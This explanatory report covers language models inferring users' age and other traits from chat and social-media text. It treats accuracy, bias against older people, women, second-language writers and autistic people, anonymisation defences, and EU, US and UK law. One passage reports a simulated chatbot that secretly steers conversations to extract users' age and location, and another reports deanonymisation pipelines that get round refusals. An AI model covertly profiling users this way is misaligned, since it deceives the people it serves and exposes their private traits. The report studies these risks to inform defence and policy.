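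With the full history, the model chose the right bracket for 52% of people, compared with 40% if everyone had been labelled 25–34. Its weighted F1 was 0.51, against 0.23 for that majority baseline and 0.48 for a gradient-boosting classifier trained on word counts, style and topics. The results vary widely by bracket (the counts are calculated from the published percentages).

| Age | People | Correctly identified | Recall | F1 |
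|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 389 | 269 | 69% | 0.64 |
| 25–34 | 424 | 216 | 51% | 0.52 |
| 35–44 | 185 | 65 | 35% | 0.36 |
| 45+ | 59 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The model identified no one aged 45 or over. This barely affects the weighted F1 because the group makes up under 6% of the sample, but the macro F1 is only 0.38. Even allowing for chance, the model would probably identify no more than about 6% of similar people in this age group.

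The model also misjudged gender more often for women than for men, getting 50% of the women and 89% of the men right. It classed 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men and 56 of the 697 men (8%) as women. The remaining errors were unusable answers. It named the right country for 95% of the Indian donors but only 53% of the Pakistani ones. When it placed someone outside the four countries, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom in 113 of 124 cases.

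Zaman and Garimella coded 600 of the model's reasons and found four recurring stereotypes:

- Technical topics suggested a man.
- Technical skill suggested a Westerner.
- Fluent English without local words suggested an American.
- Modern software, career tools and brief or informal language suggested someone aged 25 to 34.

The model assigned users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software to younger age groups. Its stated reasons may not be what drove its answers, but they fit the direction of its errors, and the errors are stronger evidence than the reasons.

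### How much history the model needed

For each person whose age the model got right, Zaman and Garimella measured how much of the history it needed to settle on the right answer. The median was 70% for age but only 5% for gender and country. The model also needed more text for women (a median of 20%) than for men (5%).

The 70% overstates how much text is needed to estimate age. Accuracy was 43% with the first 5% of the history and 49% with the first quarter, so the remaining three-quarters added only about three points. Accuracy dropped from 52% to 43% when the model had 65% of the history, then recovered at 70%. Anyone the model got wrong at 65% counts as needing at least 70%, however early it first guessed their age correctly. The average share needed was 16% among 212 of the Indian donors, against 54% for the whole sample, which also suggests that the measure is unstable.

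### Why the model found nobody over 45

Stereotypes about modern software are probably only part of the explanation, because estimates of older people's ages tend to be too low whatever the method. Nguyen and colleagues' Dutch players also underestimated older people's ages, and *How old do you think I am?*, an earlier study of Dutch Twitter users, found that both people and an automatic system had difficulty with older users. It also found that most changes in language happen at young ages, which leaves fewer clues to tell a 40-year-old from a 55-year-old. Age estimates from faces have a similar bias. The model in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) overestimated younger people's ages and underestimated older people's, with the bias changing direction between ages 30 and 40.

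The scarcity of older users also matters, as it does for trained classifiers. People aged 45 and over make up only 5.6% of this sample, so even a clue five times as common among them as among younger users would raise the chance that someone belongs to the group to just 23%. Llama was not given the proportions, but its output may have reflected an assumption that ChatGPT users are mostly young. The published precision figures imply that its output was "45+" or unusable for only about 10 to 30 of the 1,057 people.

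The kind of text is probably not the main cause. The 212 Indian donors also gave their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories, and the model identified none of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of these. The prompt for ChatGPT histories may have steered the model a little, because its only sample answer was for an 18–24-year-old. But the model did no better with the published prompt for Google searches, which had no sample answer.

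Zaman and Garimella asked for a label, not a probability for each bracket. Probabilities would show whether older people got higher "45+" scores than younger people. If so, a lower threshold for that bracket would identify some of the older people.

### What one older model can show

Zaman and Garimella used a compressed version of Llama 3.3, a model from December 2024. They chose it because it beat three smaller open models in a check on 100 people, with 51% accuracy on age against 46% for the next best. The models in Lee's test differed widely on the same three texts, so one model's errors are a poor guide to another's. A newer model might correctly identify many of the people over 45, or fail on a different group.

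The study does establish that anyone with suitable hardware can infer something about age from chat histories that contain no stated age.

The error rates may not apply to other people, because the donors were younger, more familiar with technology and more fluent in English than their countries' populations. Those over 45 may therefore be harder to recognise than typical people of their age. The study includes no minors and its lowest age bracket starts at 18, so it gives neither a false-flag rate nor a miss rate for detecting minors. It also doesn't report error rates for combinations of groups. Divided by four countries and two genders, the 59 oldest donors would average about seven per combination.

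### How an assumed trait changes what people receive

Some models will guess a user's traits from almost no evidence. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked each model to infer the writer's gender, race, income level and education, and whether the writer lived in a city. It did not test age. The questions contain no evidence of these traits, so the models should decline to answer.

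GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 named a trait almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the ChatGPT study, was among the open models that guessed most. The models usually guessed male, white, well-off, urban and highly educated. Telling them to abstain when they lacked evidence removed nearly all guesses about gender and race but left some about education.

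Panda and colleagues also tested whether a model's guess about a user's gender affects its answer. They had three models answer each question normally, then for a man and for a woman. The normal answer was closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed, but the differences in average distance were only 0.01 to 0.03, and the question's topic could explain them. A question about software might lead a model both to guess "male" and to write in a style that resembles its answers to men. The researchers also asked the models to guess, so the study doesn't show how often models do this in normal use.

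The effect is clearer when a model is told the user's trait. MIT's *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* describes tests in which three chatbots answered less accurately when a short biography presented the user as less educated or as a non-native English speaker.

Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, did a similar test with age. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote 1,320 short messages promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy to people of a stated age group, gender and American region. All three wrote less formally for people aged 18 to 24 than for any older group. On the scale of the formality classifier, the gap was 0.05 to 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.09 to 0.15 for Mistral. (Llama's published differences do not add up, though they point the same way.)

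Tone also varied with the age group a message was written for. An emotion classifier scored Llama's messages about the economy for "optimism" and "caring". The average optimism score was 0.27 in messages for young adults and 0.17 in messages for people of 65 and over, while the average caring score was 0.26 for the younger group and 0.41 for the older one. One Mistral message for older women included the line "Your grandkids and wallet will thank you." A message for young women ended, "Our health and wallets will thank us."

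Not every difference followed age. Islam's index of persuasive force, which combines confident wording, commands and verbs that suggest control, was highest for ages 45 to 64 with GPT-4o and Llama, but highest for ages 65 and over with Mistral. Islam also reports, from a smaller set of 48 messages, that the models used warmer words for older people. The ratios for this finding are hard to trust because they put every age group well above the other groups combined, which is impossible.

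Islam gave the models the user's age, so the study contains no inference errors. But if a system first guessed the age and then used such a prompt, its wrong guesses would affect the responses. A 50-year-old misread as 22 would get the casual version and have no way of knowing that another existed.

### Second-language writers, dialect speakers and autistic people

There is very little direct evidence on whether age classifiers mistake second-language writers, dialect speakers or autistic adults for younger people. Most of the closest research is about other judgements, especially whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

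**Second-language writers** have the clearest reason for concern. Nguyen and colleagues' 2014 review lists shorter words and sentences among the signs of a younger writer. *Style as a Confound* (2026) lists simpler sentences, a narrower vocabulary and more repetition as common features of non-native writing. An age classifier could therefore mistake limited English for youth. Llama's association of brief language with people aged 25 to 34 is consistent with this, although Zaman and Garimella did not test language ability separately.

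AI detectors have made a comparable mistake. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) attributed the misclassification of non-native speakers' essays to their less varied wording. *Style as a Confound* cautions that subject matter or personal habits may explain some of the difference. Writing ability can also mislead profiling tools. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) used software that predicted fairly low education for many users, and warned that non-native speakers' spelling errors might be the cause. The same could happen to age estimates for adults with low literacy, who may also write short sentences with many errors.

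**Dialect speakers** face documented bias in other tasks. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which language models judged speakers of African American English negatively from the dialect alone, but described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt mentioned race openly. Some slang that a model associates with teenagers comes from that dialect, so the model could underestimate the age of adults who have always used it. This hypothesis still needs to be tested.

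**Autistic people** may be misread in the opposite direction. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people as AI-generated, compared with 1.5% of posts from general forums. After they cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small, and the researchers could not confirm who was autistic.

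Their review is more relevant to age, because it notes that diagnostic guides describe autistic language as "formal" and "pedantic". Most models in Lee's study took a formal 17-year-old for an adult at least half the time. If the same happens to formal autistic teenagers, the main risk for them is that a system takes them for adults and leaves its protections off.

A paired test could separate the effect of language ability on predicted age from the effect of age itself. Researchers would have an editor correct the grammar and widen the vocabulary in texts by adults of known age, without changing the content, and compare the predicted ages before and after. *Style as a Confound* uses this design for AI detection. If the edited versions received higher age estimates, the classifier would be treating limited English as a sign of youth.

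### Inferred age in advertising

Zaman and Garimella warn that advertisers could use inferred traits to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing, though they did not test any advertising system. They also cite a 2025 study by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, which found that errors in inferred traits can hide discrimination from outside auditors.

Suppose a platform shows a job advertisement to 40% of 1,000 people under 45 and to 10% of 200 people aged 45 or over. An auditor has no birth dates and uses a classifier that mislabels half of the older people and a tenth of the younger ones.

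| | People | Saw the advertisement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really under 45 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Really 45 or over | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Labelled under 45 | 1,000 | 370 | 37% |
| Labelled 45 or over | 200 | 50 | 25% |

The true gap of 30 points shrinks to 12. With a classifier like Llama 3.3 in the ChatGPT study, which almost never chose "45+", the auditor would have almost no one in the older group to compare. An auditor therefore needs real ages for at least a sample of people, or a measured error rate to correct for.

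### Reducing errors without exposing more people

Giving each group its own threshold can equalise false-flag rates, but the system would then have to collect or infer another sensitive trait, such as first language or disability, for every user. Training on more text from the affected groups avoids this, because the system needs no group labels once in use. A milder response to a flag, such as asking users their age, also reduces the harm to every group that the system misjudges.

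Letting the system answer "unknown", as the abstention prompt in *DAIQ* did, helps when there is little evidence. The operator should still compare how often the system abstains for each group. If "unknown" leads to an identity check, a group with many unknowns faces the same burden as a group with many false flags.

A more basic objection is that better accuracy also exposes more people. Zaman and Garimella describe two harms: people who fit the model's stereotypes lose their privacy, and people who don't are given a false identity. In their study, the model exposed 269 of the 389 youngest adults and none of the 59 oldest. If a developer improved it to recognise half of the people over 45, it would reveal the age bracket of about 30 more people to whoever ran it.

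Being misread protects privacy poorly, however, because the system still acts on the wrong label. Whether to improve a system should depend on its purpose. A child-safety system only has to separate adults from minors, so it can become more accurate for second-language adults without recording whether they are 25 or 55. An advertising profile that stores an age bracket exposes more people as it becomes more accurate, and fixing its errors doesn't settle whether it should exist.

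Fairness tests can expose people too, because they need data about who belongs to each group. Chambers and Kelley withheld their collection of Reddit posts to prevent misuse, and they describe researchers who deleted their models for detecting autism from tweets after ethical concerns. Testing on volunteers who agree to this use is safer than labelling a service's ordinary users. Even with such volunteers, Zaman and Garimella left the caste data they collected from Indian donors out of every test, because a working caste classifier could help to legitimise caste profiling.

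## Privacy, profiling and the law

When a system infers someone's age from their messages, that person hasn't chosen to reveal it, as they would have by telling a chatbot they are 45. They usually can't see the guess, so they don't know whether it is right, and they may have no way to correct it. Deleting the one message that mentioned a birthday may not help, because the estimate can be based on hundreds of ordinary messages.

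Age inference can also reveal information that people chose to withhold years ago. If someone left their age out of their forum posts in 2015, a better model can find clues to it in those posts that nobody could use when they were written.

People are poor judges of what their words reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short synthetic comments and asked which of eight traits, including age, a language model could infer from each. Participants recognised the right trait 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They knew the study was about privacy, so people chatting normally would probably notice less. Consent is therefore a weak protection, because someone who agrees to a company analysing their messages may have little idea what the analysis can reveal.

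### The 2023 study of Reddit users

Researchers had been predicting age from text for years, but they needed labelled examples to train their models. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that general-purpose language models could infer personal traits from real posts without such training.

The researchers took 520 random Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They labelled the profiles themselves, to keep the data away from contractors, and rated how certain they were of each label. When labelling, they could search the internet and see which forum each comment came from, while the nine models they tested received only the comments.

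GPT-4 did best, matching 85.5% of the labels across eight traits and 78.3% of the age labels. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that they were in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. People spent about 112 hours on the labelling. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models needed a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time, which would be about 28 minutes.

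The 78.3% accuracy for age covers only the 120 of 520 profiles whose age labels the researchers were reasonably certain of. The model got 94 of these right, which gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 85%. The study doesn't show how often guesses would be right for the other 400. The labels were also human judgements, so a model that shared the labellers' assumptions would be marked correct when it made the same mistakes.

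Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that secretly steers a conversation to find out where the user lives and how old they are. GPT-4 generated both sides of the conversation, and the simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot got the age right 49.6% of the time. Real people might be more or less careful than simulated ones, but the experiment shows that a chatbot's operator can prompt users for clues as well as wait for them to appear.

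### What newer models changed

Later work raised accuracy mainly by organising the search for clues better. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AutoProfiler, which uses four copies of a language model: one to extract clues, one to plan what to look for, one to handle long or noisy histories, and one to check the results. The table shows accuracy in inferring the age of synthetic Reddit users.

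| Model | One prompt | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3 | 47.2% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3 | 69.4% | 75.0% |

With a single prompt, GPT-5 was barely better than GPT-4. The gains from using agents are larger but were measured on few people. GPT-4's percentages correspond to 25 and 29 correct out of 36, and most of the other figures are also consistent with a test of that size.

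The four agents, using GPT-4, took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 to profile each person from a long history of real Twitter posts. A human investigator would need about an hour. The agents produced a whole profile, so a company that wanted only an age group would pay much less.

Khan and colleagues reached 80.8% on real Reddit users, which is close to the 2023 figure, but the two studies used different people and different sources of labels, so comparing them doesn't show whether accuracy has improved.

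Anyone can now infer a speaker's personal traits from text with a small model on their own computer. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models locally on 525 synthetic conversations. Larger models usually inferred traits better than smaller ones from the same family, but Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A regulator or company therefore can't judge the risk from a model's size alone. Refusals offer little protection, since a person who runs a model privately can choose one that complies.

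An age estimate becomes more dangerous when combined with other traits. The AutoProfiler researchers took the ten Reddit users who looked easiest to identify and searched LinkedIn for people with the same inferred traits. They found fewer than five candidates for each user. One user matched a single profile on location, occupation, education and gender alone, and the inferred age strengthened the match. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports linking pseudonymous accounts to real people at scale with publicly available models. Its researchers doubt that AI companies can block this, because each step looks like harmless summarising or searching.

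### Removing explicit details

The simplest defence is to delete names, ages, dates and places, but this fails when the remaining words imply the deleted facts. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero et al., 2024) gives the example of a person who writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. If "25" is deleted, a reader can still easily work out the age, because the first iPhone came out in 2007 and the writer was therefore born in about 1998.

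In the 2023 study, the researchers ran the Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft Azure tool that masks ages, dates, places, organisations and similar details, then asked GPT-4 to infer the traits again. The effect of the masking depended on how openly people had revealed their traits.

| How hard the trait was for people to infer | Correct before masking | Correct after masking |
|---|---|---|
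| Very easy | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| Medium | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| Very hard | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking works best on facts that people stated openly and does little to hide those they only implied. The "very hard" row is based on few examples, but Zaman and Garimella found a similar pattern in donated ChatGPT histories, where they could still infer age brackets with a weighted F1 of 0.51 after removing explicit self-descriptions.

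The posts that Khan and colleagues' system cited as evidence of age made up a median of 2.6% of a user's history. When GPT-4o received only those posts, it inferred age or sex correctly 51.9% of the time, against 7.5% for the same number of random posts. A tool could warn people about those few posts instead of masking everything, though the remaining posts would usually still hold clues.

### Removing age from a model's representations

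A company may want to use text for one purpose, such as sorting support requests, without the writer's age affecting the result. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called a representation, which often contains some information about the writer's age even when nobody trained the network to detect it. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) reports such information in DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis. A separate classifier using DeepMoji's representations of tweets could tell writers aged 18 to 34 from those aged 35 and over with 67.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

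They tried to remove the trait during training. A second network, the adversary, tries to guess the writer's age group from the representation, while the main network learns to do its own task and to make the adversary fail. The main network minimises

task error − adversary's error,

so it gains when the adversary does worse. The task was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user.

The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance, but a new classifier that Elazar and Goldberg trained on the finished representations still recovered the age group 57.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% without any removal. The method had therefore removed only about a fifth of the recoverable signal, while accuracy on the main task dropped from 74.7% to 72.5%. The adversary's failure showed only that this adversary could no longer detect the age group. Using larger adversaries or several at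 once removed more of the signal, but not all of it.

Many later methods had a similar weakness. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) showed in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that a nonlinear classifier could still partly recover traits these methods were supposed to have removed. The paper's own method, Obliviator, reduces the statistical dependence between the representation and the trait step by step.

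Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, lost less useful information. Their network compresses a representation, and a second part of the network receives the compressed version plus the true value of the trait and tries to rebuild the original. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (dependence between the compressed version and the trait),

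where λ sets how strongly to remove the trait. If the second part can rebuild everything once it knows the trait, the compression has lost nothing else. On short biographies, this method cut the recovery of gender to about 56%, close to chance, and the remaining information still predicted the person's profession 74% of the time. Obliviator kept profession accuracy at only 56% to 61% for the same level of removal.

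Simai and colleagues tested gender and race, and age would probably be harder to remove. Their proof assumes that the trait is independent of the information worth keeping, but age is related to school, career stage, parenthood and retirement. They acknowledge that when the trait and the other information are related, no method can remove the first completely and preserve all of the second. The developer also needs to know the trait for every person in the training data, and so would have to collect people's ages before hiding age from a system.

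Removing traits from text representations also protects people only from whoever receives the representations. A company that keeps the original messages can run a different model on them to infer the traits.

### Rewriting the text

Staab and colleagues (2024) used language models to protect writers from having their traits inferred. One model tries to infer the writer's traits from a text and explains which clues it used. A second model makes those passages vaguer, and the process repeats for several rounds. They tested the method on 426 of the Reddit profiles, using GPT-4 for the final attempt to infer the traits. Separately, 50 people rated how well rewritten synthetic texts kept their meaning. The table converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

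| Text | Traits GPT-4 inferred correctly | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% | – |
| Azure masking | 66.3% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 rewriting, three rounds | 45.3% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 rewriting, five rounds | 41.6% | not rated |

Rewriting beat masking on both counts, and readers found the rewritten text far easier to read. GPT-4 did worse after five rounds of rewriting without the repeated attacks than after two rounds with them. But each round removed more of the meaning. Readers rated how well the text kept its meaning at 0.79 after the first round.

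The remaining 41.6% overstates how much information is left in the texts, because the measure counts lucky guesses. Some correct answers came from stereotypes, such as assuming that someone who writes about lipstick is a woman, but a correct guess still exposes the person's trait.

Broad categories were harder to hide than specific ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the writer's city in 1.3% of cases but the country in 46.1%. Staab and colleagues did not report the same comparison for age, but the same pattern probably holds, because a text can lose every hint that its writer is 43 and still read as if an adult wrote it. Whether a writer is under 18 may therefore be one of the hardest facts about age to hide.

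Participants in Wang and colleagues' survey were less successful than ChatGPT at rewriting their own text to hide a personal trait. They were told which trait was exposed, and their rewrites hid it in 28% of cases, compared with 50% for ChatGPT with a simple prompt. The most common strategy was paraphrasing, which appeared in about 60% of the 124 classified rewrites and often left the clue in place. In one example, replacing "MBA" with "my degree" hid the writer's education, while a version that kept "MBA" and dropped another word did not. Making the text vaguer or more general worked more often, but few of the classified rewrites did either.

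More recent systems train a model specifically to anonymize text. *AgentStealth* (2025) reports 16.9% more anonymity than the approach of Staab and colleagues at the same level of text quality. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to infer traits, rewrite the text and assess what the rewrite has lost. Such a model could run on the user's device, so the user would not have to send the unprotected text to an outside company.

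None of this is guaranteed to work, because a stronger model or one with more background knowledge may find clues that the test model missed. With chatbots, rewriting can also remove information needed to answer the request. For example, a user who wants help with a school assignment has to tell the chatbot about the assignment, even though it is a clue to their age.

### The dispute over child protection

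Supporters of age inference argue that it spares most people an identity check. If 5% of users were under 18, for example, only about 10% of users would face a check at the error rates of Zhang and colleagues' system. Checking everybody creates collections of identity documents, which can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

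Critics answer that the system has to analyse everyone's messages to find the few users whose age needs checking. Chatbot conversations can cover illness, sex, debt and family trouble, so the analysis may be more intrusive than a single look at a driving licence. People it misclassifies still have to show the licence. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation also object to age checks in general, because they make it harder to read and speak anonymously.

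A simple comparison shows where the two sides disagree. Let *w* be the harm to one person from the analysis of their messages, *v* the harm from an identity check, and *q* the share of users whom the system sends to a check. Inference costs each user *w* + *qv* on average, and checking everyone costs *v*. Inference is less intrusive overall when

*w* < (1 − *q*)*v*.

If *q* is 10%, inference is the less harmful option as long as the analysis does less than 90% as much harm as a check. Supporters usually have in mind a company that already stores and scans the messages for safety, where one more automated analysis adds little harm. *w* is large in the case critics usually have in mind, a company that keeps a permanent profile and may later use it for advertising.

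The comparison uses an average, which doesn't show that some adults bear both harms. These adults may come disproportionately from groups that the system misclassifies. The comparison also leaves out some minors whom inference misses but a reliable check would catch, so the two options don't provide the same protection.

Less intrusive checks weaken the case for inference. In 2025 the European Commission published a design for an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. If such a proof did a tenth of the harm of uploading an ID, *v* would fall to a tenth, and inference would have to be nearly harmless to remain the better option. People without accepted documents would still need another way to establish their age.

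Inferring age is easiest to justify when most of a service's users are adults, the system uses only messages that the company already holds, and a flag leads to milder content rather than a demand for ID. It is much harder to justify if the company has to start reading private or deleted conversations, or if a flag blocks people from the service.

### European data protection law

Several of the laws discussed here are under revision, so anyone relying on a rule should check its current text. In the EU, the main one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there.

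An inferred age is personal data when a company can link it to an identifiable person. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to such a person, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that this includes opinions and assessments. A wrong estimate attached to a user's account is therefore personal data too.

Predicting an age group from messages is profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, sorting people by an age already on record is not necessarily profiling. A company that starts inferring ages instead of using stated ones may therefore take on new duties.

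Age is not one of the GDPR's sensitive categories, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. But the messages used to infer age may well contain such facts, and the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can count as sensitive even when they reveal such a fact only indirectly. A system that stores quotations as evidence of age, as Zhang and colleagues' system does, could accumulate remarks about puberty, pregnancy or illness. Storing only the inferred age group is safer, but reviewers then can't check the evidence.

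A company also needs a legal basis for the processing. It can rely on its legitimate interests if these outweigh the user's, or on a legal obligation if a law requires the check. The choice affects the user's right to object. If the company relies on legitimate interests, a user can object for reasons specific to their situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds, which may include child safety. If a user objects to profiling for direct marketing, the company must always stop.

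Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and it requires safeguards. When the basis is a contract or consent, these include the rights to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. Closing a paid account is much more likely to count as a significant effect than filtering some violent content. Moving an adult to a teen version falls somewhere between, and no general rule settles whether it counts.

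A company can't avoid Article 22 by buying its age scores from someone else. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision, because lenders relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose age score determines what a service does. An automated selfie check after the decision lets the user contest it but does not provide human intervention.

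Users can ask what age a company has inferred for them and have it corrected. Age is easier to correct than most inferred traits, such as reliability, because everyone has a true age. But proving it may require users to give the company more personal data than it already had. The EU Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people can ask for an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A list of "signals" that doesn't explain how they affected the decision may not meet that standard.

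The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including its definition of personal data and Article 22. These changes could affect much of the analysis above.

### The European Data Protection Board on age assurance

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a statement on age assurance in February 2025. Two of its ten principles are directly relevant to language-based systems. Under these, age assurance should be proportionate to the risk and should not give companies new ways to identify, locate, profile or track people.

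An age classifier has difficulty satisfying the second principle because it works by profiling. An operator can argue that it uses messages it already holds, keeps only an "under 18" or "18 or over" result, and uses that result for nothing else. A system that keeps a continuously updated record of each user's language and habits would be harder to defend. The statement also calls for effective methods and for ways to challenge a wrong automated decision. A company can't show that its method is effective with an accuracy figure from a balanced test.

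The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to protect them, but does not oblige the platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. The act mainly concerns services that publish users' content, so its relevance to private conversations with a chatbot is less clear.

### Whether the EU AI Act reaches text

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "biometric categorisation", which means assigning people to categories using their biometric data. Biometric data come from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face. The act lists age among the categories, but what someone writes is not ordinarily biometric data.

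Under guidelines the Commission published in February 2025, a system that infers emotion from the content of written text does not use biometric data, but one that infers it from how a person types does. If the same reasoning applies to age, a classifier that uses only words falls outside the rules on biometric categorisation, but adding typing rhythm or voice could bring it within them.

| Input | Likely treatment of age inference |
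|---|---|
| Words in a chat or transcript | Not biometric categorisation |
| Typing rhythm | Possibly biometric categorisation |
| Voice or face | Biometric categorisation in most cases |

The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that deduce race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, so even biometric age estimation is not banned outright. Biometric systems that infer other protected traits can count as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

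Two other parts of the act do apply to text. The act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A system that guessed who was elderly from their messages and then pressured them into bad investments could fall under this ban. The act also treats a system used in one of its listed areas, such as recruitment, as high-risk whenever it profiles people. A hiring tool that estimated applicants' ages from their cover letters would face the rules for high-risk systems as well as age discrimination law.

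### American rules

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It applies to services aimed at these children and to other services with "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, updated its COPPA Rule in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. The update added biometric identifiers and government ID numbers to the definition of personal information and tightened the limits on keeping data.

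The COPPA Rule does not specify whether a classifier's score counts as actual knowledge. If a user answers an age question with 11, the company clearly has that knowledge. A 70% probability is less clear, but a company that ignored many such scores would be taking a legal risk. It is safer to treat a high score as a reason to ask the user's age or verify it. In February 2026 the FTC announced that it would not take action under the rule against general services that collect data solely to establish users' ages, if they meet conditions such as deleting the data promptly.

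COPPA does nothing for users aged 13 to 17, and states have begun to fill the gap for chatbots.

- **New York's** law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. These duties apply to users of every age, so the operator doesn't need to know who is a minor.
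- **California's SB 243** took effect in January 2026. It adds duties for users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, including reminders at least every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit images.
- **Washington and Oregon** passed their own companion-chatbot laws in 2026, both due to take effect in January 2027.

Laws that base an operator's duties on what it knows about a user's age give companies a reason not to infer age, unless courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Inferring age creates a record showing that the company had reason to think a user was 15. Without that record, the company can say it did not know.

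California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, instead requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at setup and pass an age bracket to apps that request it. A developer who receives the bracket is treated as knowing the user's age bracket, but must use its own internal information if that is "clear and convincing" evidence of a different age. A language classifier with 40% precision would hardly meet this standard for an individual user, but repeated statements by the user that they are 13 might. Apps could therefore rely on the device's age bracket first and use age inference to catch false ages, such as those set on a shared or parent's device.

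### British guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addresses this kind of age inference in its Children's Code, which applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use. A service can either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or apply the code's protections to everyone. The second option avoids profiling users to estimate their age.

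The code allows a service to use AI to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, or to check whether that behaviour fits the age they gave. The service must tell users beforehand, collect as little data as possible and not use the data for anything else. According to the code, these estimates usually become more certain as a person uses the service more, so they are poorly suited to risks that arise in the first conversation.

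The UK's version of Article 22 is now looser than the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant automated decisions in more circumstances when they don't use sensitive data. Companies must still tell people about such decisions, let them object and provide human intervention on request.

Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, sets a stricter standard for services that must keep children away from pornography and other very harmful content. Their age assurance must be "highly effective", meaning technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Ofcom's 2025 guidance lists methods that could qualify, such as matching a face to photo ID, estimating age from a face, and checks through a bank or mobile operator. Estimating age from conversation is not on the list. The list isn't exhaustive, but an operator would have to show that a language classifier meets all four criteria,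 which is unlikely with error rates like those in published tests.

The act applies to services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography, so whether Ofcom's rules apply to a chatbot depends on its features.

### Questions to settle before inferring anyone's age

An operator should be able to answer these questions in writing before running a classifier on real users:

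- **Does the service need to know anyone's age?** If the protections would barely bother adults, applying them to everyone needs no profiling.
- **Which age boundary matters?** If it is 18, the system should record only which side of it a user falls on.
- **Which text will the system analyse?** Messages that the company already scans for safety are easier to justify than deleted, temporary or private ones, and every message needs a legal basis in each country where the service operates.
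- **What will the company keep, and for how long?** Storing quotations helps reviewers but may create a file of sensitive remarks.
- **Who else could use the estimate?** The advertising team and outside partners should have no access to an age inferred for child safety.
- **How will users find out?** They need to know that the system exists, what it concluded about them and how that changed the service.
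- **Can a misjudged person correct the result without an ID?** If a selfie or a document is the only route, the operator should count how many adults will face that demand, including in the groups that the system misreads most.
- **Who reviews a contested decision?** A company that relies on a vendor's score still needs someone with the authority and the information to overrule it.
- **What result would lead the company to switch the system off?** Setting the acceptable rates of false flags and missed minors before launch makes it harder to excuse bad ones afterwards.
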